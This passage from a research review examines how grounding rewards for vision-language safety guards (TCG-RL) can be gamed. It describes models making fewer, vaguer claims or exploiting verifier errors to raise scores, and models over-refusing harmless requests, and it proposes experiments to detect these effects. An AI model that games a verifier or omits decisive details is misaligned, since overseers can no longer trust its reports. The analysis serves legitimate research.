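Wang and colleagues give grounding a separate score in the reward and then measure it. Their method, Tool-Contrastive Grounding Reinforcement Learning (TCG-RL), trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B and builds on the training code for Thyme, the guard that learns to run image operations while it reasons. The model can crop, resize or rotate a meme before giving a verdict.

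Before training, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes one rationale for each training meme without using tools. The scoring procedure from the audit gives this reference rationale a Visual Evidence Score (VES), the share of its visual facts that a verifier accepts. The reference score stays fixed during training, when the model writes eight responses to each meme and the same procedure scores their rationales.

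For a response $\tau$ to a meme $q$ with image $I$, the comparison is

$$
\Delta(\tau,q) = \text{VES}(\tau,I) - \text{VES}_{\text{ref}}(q),
$$

and the contrastive reward is

$$
R_{\text{TCG}}(\tau,q) = \lambda_{\text{cf}} \times
\begin{cases}
+1 & \text{if } \Delta(\tau,q) > \epsilon,\\
0 & \text{if } |\Delta(\tau,q)| \le \epsilon,\\
-1 & \text{if } \Delta(\tau,q) < -\epsilon.
\end{cases}
$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ stops small differences from counting. The total reward is

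$$
R(\tau) = \lambda_{\text{fmt}}\,r_{\text{fmt}}(\tau) + \lambda_{\text{verdict}}\,r_{\text{verdict}}(\tau) + \lambda_{\text{faith}}\,F(\tau) + R_{\text{TCG}}(\tau,q),
$$

where the first two terms reward the right format and the right verdict, and $F$ rewards grounding directly. Wang and colleagues do not give the values of $\epsilon$ or of the weights.

The formula does not depend on whether the model used a tool, although the paper describes the method as rewarding tool use only when it improves grounding. A response that uses no crops still earns the full bonus if its VES is far enough above the reference.

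Despite the word "contrast", the reference is the same for all eight responses in a group, so it acts as a pass mark. If the reference is 75 and the tolerance is 5 points, rationales that score 82 and 100 get the same bonus. If all eight pass, the bonus raises every reward equally and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average. The contrastive term can therefore change what the model learns only when some of the eight responses pass and others don't, or when some fall far enough below the reference to be penalised.

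### TCG-RL's results

Each cell gives accuracy first and VES second.

| Method | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reasoning, no extra training | 66.4 / 73.3 | 56.9 / 76.4 | 71.4 / 81.4 | 60.2 / 75.7 |
| Plain GRPO | 74.0 / 71.2 | 61.4 / 74.8 | 76.6 / 79.9 | 69.6 / 75.6 |
| Thyme | 78.9 / 71.4 | 65.1 / 76.2 | 78.3 / 80.7 | 74.6 / 77.5 |
| TCG-RL without the contrastive term | 74.8 / 81.9 | 64.5 / 88.1 | 78.2 / 90.0 | 71.8 / 86.7 |
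| TCG-RL | 78.0 / 94.5 | 65.3 / 97.0 | 77.3 / 97.8 | 76.8 / 95.8 |

Plain GRPO raised accuracy by 4.5 to 9.4 points, while VES fell slightly on every dataset, so the training improved the verdicts without improving the descriptions. This is stronger evidence than the audit's comparison of different guards, because the starting model is the same.

Adding grounding to the reward raised VES by 10 to 13 points over plain GRPO, and the contrastive term added another 8 to 13. On Harm-C, the share of facts that the verifier rejected fell from 26.7 per cent with direct reasoning to 5.5 per cent with TCG-RL. Accuracy was a little lower than Thyme's on two datasets and a little higher on the other two.

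A grounding reward clearly changes what the model writes, but it is harder to tell how much of the change comes from seeing the memes more accurately. The model could also have learned which false claims the verifier accepts, or learned to make fewer claims that can be wrong.

### Training and testing with the same scorer

Wang and colleagues use the same procedure to reward rationales in training and to score them in the test. The test memes are different, so the model cannot simply have memorised which claims pass, but it had 150 epochs of training to adapt to what the scorer tends to accept. Direct reasoning, plain GRPO and Thyme were not trained with that scorer, so the comparison favours TCG-RL.

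If the verifier accepts true facts more readily than false ones, the earlier formula for verifier errors caps the measured score at $s$, the chance of accepting a true fact. For TCG-RL to score 97.8 on MAMI, the verifier must therefore have accepted about 98 per cent or more of the true facts in those rationales. Newer verifiers may well be that good, but the model may also have learned to favour facts that are easy to confirm, such as the wording of a large caption.

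The greater concern is $f$, the chance that the verifier accepts a false fact, because training can raise it. If $s$ is 98 per cent and $f$ is 30 per cent, TCG-RL's score of 94.5 on Harm-C means that 94.9 per cent of its facts are true. But if the model has learned to make mostly the same kinds of mistake as the verifier, so that $f$ is 80 per cent for its false claims, the same score means that only 80.6 per cent are true. These rates are hypothetical. Even 80.6 per cent would be better than direct reasoning, which comes to 63.7 per cent under the first set of rates, but the improvement would be much smaller than it appears in the table.

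### "Cough drops" and "a product"

A model can also get a higher VES even when the verifier makes no mistakes. On the meme where Thyme mistook a bottle of bleach for cough drops, TCG-RL quoted both captions ("Sir... it's time for your medicine" and "I hear it kills the virus"), mentioned "a political figure and a product", and warned about misinformation on the virus and its treatment. Unlike Thyme, it correctly judged the meme harmful.

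Replacing "cough drops" with "a product" removes a false claim, which raises the VES. But the rationale still doesn't mention the bleach that makes the joke dangerous. "A product" could also describe cough drops, so a moderator reading the rationale cannot tell whether the model recognised the bottle. The model may have reached its verdict from the captions alone.

Wang and colleagues' other example, the meme with the spray bottle and the joke about suicide, follows the same pattern. TCG-RL quoted the caption about suicide, wrote that a second caption "adds to the context", and left out the bottle, which Thyme had misidentified. Its VES was 100 per cent, against Thyme's 87. Both TCG-RL rationales also begin with nearly the same sentences about zooming in on the text. Two examples are too few to establish what the model usually does, but Wang and colleagues describe its rationales as more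 concise.

Leaving out difficult details could account for a large gain in VES. A model that stated ten easy facts and ten hard ones about each meme, and got 95 per cent of the easy facts and 52 per cent of the hard ones right, would have a VES of 73.5 per cent. If it stopped stating the hard facts, its VES would rise to 95 per cent with no improvement in perception, and the number of true facts per meme would fall from about 15 to fewer than 10. The audit found that relations and fine attributes failed most often, so training that rewards a higher VES also favours leaving them out.

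Three invented sentences about the flour photograph show how the reward would apply here, with a reference score of 80 per cent and a tolerance of 5 points.

| Sentence | True facts | VES | Contrastive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| White powder lies on a counter beside a digital scale and two syringes. | 4 of 9 | 44% | −1 |
| White powder lies on a counter beside a torn paper bag printed FLOUR and a digital scale. | 9 of 11 | 82% | 0 |
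| A substance lies on a surface. | 3 of 3 | 100% | +1 |

The second sentence includes the only detail that identifies the powder, but the third gets the highest reward. The verdict reward would counteract this only when the model needs to write the detail down to judge correctly.

A rationale that says less can also get a better Safety Attribution Score (SAS), because the judge does not count unmentioned harm as under-flagging. TCG-RL's higher SAS therefore does not rule out vagueness. It scored 82.7 on Harm-C, against 80.7 for direct reasoning, and the gain was larger on MAMI.

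Accuracy is the best evidence that the rationales are still informative. When Wang and colleagues added the contrastive term, accuracy rose from 74.8 to 78.0 per cent on Harm-C, as expected if the model inspects memes more closely, but fell from 78.2 to 77.3 per cent on MAMI.

### Rewards that count omissions

Research on image captions gives direct evidence that this kind of training can make a model say less. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) used GRPO to train a 32B model to write long captions. With a reward based on a single 0–10 score from Gemini 3 Pro, invented details became rarer, but the captions became much shorter and left out more. When the judge had no reference caption, the model's average F1 on a captioning test fell from 69.5 to 65.8, and its F1 for the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1. F1 drops for both wrong and missing details.

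SaFeR-VLM's reward is also based on overall scores, so it could have the same effect. Its deduction for vague grounding and its credit for complete answers should help prevent that. TCG-RL's published formula has no comparable term.

*ClaimDiff-RL* then scored false details and missing details separately and gave serious errors more weight. The table gives the average numbers of false and missing details per caption.

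| Extra weight for serious errors | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| Moderate | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| Strong | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Fewer inventions came with more omissions at each step. Anyone who reported only the first column would see steady improvement.

A reward can include both. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, warn that a model can exploit a reward for correct objects alone by mentioning fewer objects. They combine precision $P$, the share of mentioned objects that are in the image, with recall $Q$, the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions:

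$$
\text{score} = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}.
$$

With this reward, the share of InstructBLIP's captions that contained an invented object fell from 59.1 to 17.8 per cent, while recall fell only slightly, from 71.3 to 70.2 per cent. *BalCapRL* (2026) applies the same idea to atomic statements.

For safety rationales, recall should cover only the details that decide the verdict. In the flour example, the label might be the only such detail. The vague sentence would then have 100 per cent precision, zero recall and a score of zero. The sentence with the label and the invented scale would score 90 per cent, so the invented scale would still need a separate penalty.

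Rewarding detail of any kind would encourage padding. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that rewarding text-only models for detail led them to add true statements that had little to do with the question. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 36.9 per cent of the time. A reward for factuality and relevance raised that to 54.4 per cent.

Smaller rules can block other easy ways to score well. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets precision to zero when a caption contains no claims. *ClaimDiff-RL* gives a neutral reward when the judge finds nothing to compare, and penalises repeated hedges such as "possibly". Penalising hedges would need care in a safety guard, which should express uncertainty when a bottle is hard to identify.

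### What an independent check would need

People, or at least a verifier that comes from another developer and played no part in training, should score TCG-RL's rationales. A small sample would be enough to tell whether most of the 21-point gain on Harm-C is real. If reviewers checked 300 facts from TCG-RL and 300 from direct reasoning, the margin of error for each would be about five percentage points or less, or somewhat more if many facts came from the same memes. In a similar check in *ClaimDiff-RL*, three experts reviewed about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87 per cent correct.

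The check would also have to measure what the rationales leave out. Wang and colleagues' software already stores the number of facts in each reference rationale, so they could report the same number for the trained model. Reviewers could list, before reading any rationale, the one or two details that make each meme harmful or harmless, such as the bleach, and then count how often each model names them. People should do at least part of this work, because *ClaimDiff-RL* found that Gemini's counts and GPT-5.2's had a correlation of 0.54 for hallucinations but only 0.33 for missing facts.

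Wang and colleagues could test whether image tools produce the gain by running the trained model with its tools switched off. If VES stayed near 94.5, closer inspection at the time of the verdict would not explain the gain. They could also train a version without tools, using the same reward.

Nobody has counted the false statements in SaFeR-VLM's reasoning traces, so it needs a more basic test. Yi and colleagues could train one model with the published scoring prompt and another with the same prompt minus the hallucination rule, then have people check both models' traces against the images.

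## Whether fine-tuning on flawed traces teaches judgments that ignore the image

A student model fine-tuned on flawed traces learns to reproduce their false statements. It may also learn to judge safety without using the image, which would be a more serious problem.

To state this precisely, suppose two students start from the same model and train on the same images, requests and verdicts. One gets accurate traces, and the other gets traces with false visual statements. The hypothesis is that training on the false statements makes verdicts depend less on the image. In terms of $g$, the difference the picture makes to how often a model refuses or warns, the hypothesis predicts

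$$
g_{\text{flawed}} < g_{\text{accurate}}.
$$

### Three things a student might learn

A good model helps with the request about packing "this" into small bags for a school fair when the bag in the photograph is labeled FLOUR. It refuses the same request when the label is changed to RAT POISON.

A student model might learn to overclaim, or state details it cannot perceive. For example, it might name a powder whose label is too small for it to read, because the traces it trained on always named the powder. *Bridging the Visual Gap* (2024) suggests, in the case of captions, that a model forced to predict details it cannot make out may hallucinate more. If so, even an accurate trace can do harm when the teacher model sees details that the student cannot.

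A student might instead learn to judge from the request, refusing because of the words "small bags" and "school" regardless of the label. *Safety Mirage* describes this shortcut.

The student may also judge from the image but write a description that has little to do with its judgment. For example, it might refuse the rat poison and help with the flour, yet mention a digital scale both times. I will call this decorative description.

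| Test | Overclaiming | Judging from the request | Decorative description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the label from FLOUR to RAT POISON | The verdict changes correctly only if the label is easy to read | The verdict stays the same | The verdict changes correctly |
| Enlarge the label | The description and verdict improve | The verdict stays the same | The verdict was already right, and the scale remains |
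| Replace the photograph with a blank | The student describes objects, and its verdict follows from them | The verdict stays the same | The student may describe objects, but its verdict does not follow from them |
| Insert a false description into the trace | The verdict follows the description | The verdict stays the same | The verdict still follows the image |

One student could show more than one of these patterns, for example by overclaiming about small labels and judging from the request when the topic is drugs.

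### Which errors should do the most damage

In supervised fine-tuning, a student learns how often its teacher writes each word, given the image and the request. Suppose a teacher's traces about drugs mention a scale 90 per cent of the time when the image shows one, and 60 per cent of the time when it doesn't. A student that matches this teacher perfectly mentions scales at the same rates, so the presence of a scale in the image raises the rate by only 30 percentage points. If the teacher never mentioned a scale that wasn't there, the difference would be 90 points.

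Random errors should do less damage than errors that fit the topic of the request. If the teacher sometimes adds a bicycle or a lamp at random, the student can't use the request to predict which object will be added, so it has little to learn from the mistake. But safety teachers often have the risk category or can infer it from the request, so their errors are likely to fit the topic.

Even when every trace is accurate, a student model could learn to judge from the request alone if the requests reveal the verdicts, as they do in the MIS training set.

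### No direct test

No published experiment appears to have compared matched student models trained on accurate and corrupted safety traces. The 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues instead compares ways of producing and rewarding rationales.

SafeCoT provides the closest comparison in safety. Training on image-based rationales gave a higher $g$ than training on templates in three of four students. But with 300 requests, the margin of error on a difference between two students can reach about 11 points, and only LLaMA's 22-point difference exceeds that. The templates were also vaguer and more repetitive, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

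There is moderately strong indirect evidence that models rely heavily on the request when they judge safety, and that their answers can stay right while their reasoning gets worse. The indirect evidence that false visual statements in training cause either problem is weak.

### Do errors in the chain cause errors in the answer?

In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two reasoning models, R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka, with their base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They tested the models on AMBER, a benchmark with more than 15,000 yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations. Both reasoning models hallucinated more than the base model. R1-Onevision answered 81.5 per cent of the questions correctly and MM-Eureka 83.3 per cent. The paper gives the base model's score only in a chart.

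R1-Onevision's result fits the worry that flawed traces teach a model to ignore the image, since its developers trained it partly by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. But MM-Eureka, which Fang and colleagues say learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, also did worse than the base model. Imitating flawed traces can't explain MM-Eureka's result, so training a model to reason at length may itself increase hallucination.

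Fang and colleagues also used 300 photographs to measure attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from earlier tokens. The reasoning models gave a smaller share of their attention to the image than the base model did. Some of this difference is expected, because a long chain of reasoning adds many text tokens that take up part of the attention.

Changing what a model learns to write may also have little effect on its attention. *VIGOR* (2026) tests whether models attend to the parts of an image that should support a concept. Fine-tuning models to locate objects more accurately in their output improved the benchmark's two measures by at most 0.2 and 0.4 points. If that training barely changes what a model attends to, training on flawed descriptions might not change it much either. That would favour the explanation that the descriptions are decorative over the explanation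 that the model judges from the request, but neither study tested safety verdicts.

Fang and colleagues tested whether errors spread from the reasoning chain to the answer by having models describe photographs and separating the chains with invented objects from those without. Most answers that followed a chain with an invented object also contained one, at a higher rate than for the base model, while answers that followed a chain without one almost never did.

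The analysis is described as causal, but it only shows that errors in the chain and errors in the answer occur together. Difficult photographs could produce the same pattern even if errors in the chain had no effect on the answer. Suppose half the photographs are hard, and the chain and the answer each go wrong independently, 90 per cent of the time on hard photographs and 1 per cent on easy ones. The answer would then be wrong in 89 per cent of cases with a flawed chain and 9 per cent of cases with a clean one. A causal test would change the chain while keeping the photograph the same.

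Their training method gives somewhat better evidence. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B, corrects each chain, and the student learns through preference training to prefer the corrected version. The rejected versions include the student's original output, an output written with part of the image masked, and one written after an instruction to make things up. The share of captions with an invented object fell in all five models they trained, by 1.7 to 5.4 percentage points.

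The preferred examples also ended with reference answers, so the corrected chains may not explain all of the improvement. For one model, Orsta-R1, Fang and colleagues removed the part of the training that applied only to the chain. The share of captions with an invented object was then 37.3 per cent instead of 35.3, a difference of six captions out of 300. The effect was in the expected direction but very small, and the test measured captions rather than safety verdicts. The hypothesis is about models that learn to imitate false chains, and none of their student models did.

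### Earlier evidence from REVERIE

*Reflective Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rationales can reduce hallucination. Its dataset, REVERIE, has about 115,000 questions about images. Each question has a correct answer and usually at least one plausible wrong answer, and every answer has a rationale. The "negative rationales" are meant to explain correctly why the wrong answers are wrong, so they aren't examples of flawed traces.

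Zhang and colleagues tested the students on POPE, which asks whether a given object is in an image. In its hardest set, the absent objects are ones often seen with the objects shown, such as a scale when the image shows white powder.

| Training data | Accuracy, random objects (%) | Accuracy, hardest objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 86.87 | 76.83 |
| Answers and positive rationales | 85.60 | 77.23 |
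| Answers and negative rationales | 86.25 | 77.73 |
| Answers and both kinds | 87.15 | 79.37 |

Positive and negative rationales together helped most where guessing from common associations would mislead the model. Positive rationales alone barely helped on the hardest objects and slightly lowered accuracy on randomly chosen ones. Most safety datasets contain only rationales for the expected verdict, so they are more like the positive rationales alone than the combination.

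One of their ablations comes close to comparing noisy and clean traces. Gemini-Pro checked whether the positive and negative rationales for a question agreed and removed those that did not. The trained model scored 83.5 per cent on POPE without this filtering and 83.8 with it. Its score on MMBench, another general benchmark, changed by only 0.2 points.

This suggests that students tolerate some noise, but the filter was weak. Gemini-Pro compared the rationales with each other, so two rationales that mentioned the same nonexistent scale would pass. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many false statements the filter removed.

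The arrangement of the text made a larger difference. When Zhang and colleagues put the positive and negative rationales for a question into one training conversation, the POPE score fell from 83.8 to 79.5 or 82.4, depending on the order. They suggest that the student copied information from the earlier rationale and had less need to learn from the image. A safety request that reveals the verdict could have a similar effect because it also gives the student an easier source of information than the image.

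Later work has used misleading text to make models rely more on images. *PerturboLLaVA* (2025) reduces hallucination by adding text during training that fits general knowledge but conflicts with the picture, so a model that trusts the text makes errors. A flawed safety trace instead puts the misleading text in the training target, so the student lowers its training loss by reproducing it. The preference training by Fang and colleagues is loosely related to this later work, since it uses false reasoning as an example to avoid.

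### The case for tolerance

Research on text-only models gives good reason to doubt that flawed traces do much harm. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) trained a model on worked solutions damaged in different ways and measured its average accuracy across reasoning benchmarks.

| Training solutions | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All correct | 66.3 |
| All with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
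| 70 per cent of digits corrupted | 62.0 |
| All digits corrupted | 2.7 |

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports a similar result with separate training sets of 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions. Student models trained only on the incorrect solutions kept most of the improvement in mathematics. In science, coding and general reasoning, the two sets gave nearly the same average performance.

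Apparently these students learned mainly how to organise long reasoning, and already had the knowledge it required. A vision-language model might similarly learn from a flawed trace to describe the image, apply a rule and reach a verdict, but use its own perception for the description.

Unlike randomly corrupted digits, errors that follow a pattern can be learned, so a model can learn to associate drug requests with scales. *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (2024) found another limit to models' tolerance of errors. Models trained on step-by-step calculations with lists of integers tolerated local errors that left the rest of the calculation intact, but did much worse with errors that changed every later step. An invented syringe in a safety trace can have this wider effect, because everything after it may concern drug use.

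A model's answers can also stay correct while its reasoning gets worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited a model before and after it learned medical reasoning from a teacher's traces. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1 to 37.5 per cent, excluding steps the audit could not classify. Filtering by the final answer would have missed the decline in reasoning. The study did not compare students trained on clean and corrupted traces, so it doesn't show that errors in the teacher's traces caused it.

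A similar separation can occur in safety, where plain GRPO improved verdicts but not descriptions. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, give a more extreme example, but in their case the reasoning was better than the final output. They asked VisionReasoner-7B to pick out people by stereotype, for example by drawing a box around whoever in a picture uses drugs. Its reasoning supported refusing 64.5 per cent of the requests, but it drew a box in more than 99 per cent of cases. The reasoning therefore had little effect on the final output, as in decorative description.

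### Why higher safety scores cannot settle it

The students in the earlier sections became much safer on most benchmarks. A student can get a high score on many of these benchmarks without looking at the image, so the gains do not show that flaws in the traces did no harm.

In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that safety training without images can raise a vision-language model's safety scores. After such training, LLaVA-v1.5-7B's share of safe responses rose from 50.6 to 96.4 per cent on SafeBench and from 25.3 to 99.6 per cent on VLSafe. They also ran a safety classifier on four benchmarks with and without the images. When it judged an image-text pair harmful, it nearly always judged the text alone harmful too, with a difference of less than one percentage point on each benchmark.

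Hu and colleagues then built VLSBench, which has 2,241 harmful image-text pairs in which the request sounds innocent. Models trained only on text did worse on it than models trained on images and text. VLSBench therefore rules out the simplest shortcut, which is to judge the text alone. But it excludes safe pairs, so a model that always refuses would still do well.

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tests joint judgment more completely. It uses 8,187 pairs of real images and requests, and people labelled the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. One pair combines a harmless photograph of a rooftop with the text "I've always wondered what falling feels like", which together suggest a risk of self-harm.

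Models classified about 90 per cent of pairs correctly when the image and text were both unsafe, but only about 20 to 55 per cent when each was safe alone and the combination was unsafe. Random guessing among three labels would give 33 per cent. Across the whole benchmark, one model had classified the image and the text correctly on their own in 34 per cent of its errors, so better perception would not be enough to fix those errors.

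Palaskar and colleagues also found that a model's verdicts on image-text combinations agreed more with its verdicts on the text than with those on the image. They conclude that text dominates. Some of this agreement is legitimate, because their labelling rules make any combination with clearly unsafe text unsafe. They also didn't compare models before and after training on safety traces, so the result describes a general weakness that flawed traces might worsen but didn't necessarily cause.

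Asking models to assess the image, the text and then the two together helped the weaker ones. GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 45.8 to 54.4, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 42.3 to 51.4. Gemini 2.5's score fell slightly from 65.3 to 64.3, well below the human score of 91.0. Reasoning can therefore improve joint judgment, but a student model that reasons before its verdict won't necessarily combine the image and text well.

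High scores can also come with more refusals of harmless requests, as they did after training on TiS and MIS. This could happen because the student judges from the topic, or because it interprets the image correctly but is too cautious.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would vary only the traces. It could pair each of 2,000 requests with one safe and one unsafe photograph, making 4,000 examples, about as many as MIS has. A model then could not predict the verdict from the request alone. Researchers would train copies of one model on five versions of this set.

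| Training set | How researchers make it |
|---|---|
| Verified | People check every visual statement and correct any errors |
| Corrupted to fit the request | Each verified trace gains two false details that suit the topic, such as a scale in a trace about drugs |
| Corrupted at random | Each verified trace gains two false details unrelated to the topic |
| Image-shuffled | Each request keeps its verified trace and verdict but gets a random image from the set |
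| Verdict only | The examples contain no traces |

The false details should be mistakes that teacher models actually make, and each should replace a true detail so that the traces stay the same length. The verdicts would be the same in every version.

The image-shuffled set provides a reference point. In that set, the image gives no information about either the trace or the verdict, so the student can learn only to write a plausible description and reach a verdict that fits it. Any dependence on the image that remains must come from the original model. The researchers could then express the damage from corrupted traces as

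$$
D = \frac{g_{\text{verified}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{verified}} - g_{\text{shuffled}}}.
$$

If $g$ were 50 points with verified traces, 40 with corrupted ones and 5 with shuffled images, $D$ would be 10/45, or 22 per cent. A value near zero would mean that false details barely reduce $g$, and a value near 100 per cent would mean that they reduce it as much as unrelated images do.

The test requests would be new, and each student would respond to four versions of the image:

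- The original photograph.
- The photograph that makes the opposite verdict correct.
- A blank picture, for which the best response is usually to ask what "this" is.
- A minimally edited photograph, such as the one with RAT POISON on the label. A control edit of similar size, such as a change to the colour of the child's shirt, would show whether the student reacts to any edit at all.

People would count the false statements in each trace and check whether it mentions the detail that decides the verdict.

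The researchers should also replace the student's description with a true or false one and let the student continue to the verdict. If a false mention of syringes makes the student refuse to help with the flour, errors in the trace can cause errors in the verdict. The causal analysis by Fang and colleagues lacks this step.

With 1,000 test requests, the margin of error would be at most 4.4 percentage points on $g$ and about six points on a difference between two students. The researchers should train each version at least three times, because two runs on the same data can also differ. That makes 15 training runs on a small model. Having people check the traces would probably cost more than the computing.

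They should then repeat the experiment with requests that reveal the verdict. If $g$ is low even with verified traces, the choice of examples teaches students to judge from the request, and cleaning the traces will not fix that. If $g$ is high with verified traces and drops when the false details fit the request, the flawed traces are the cause.
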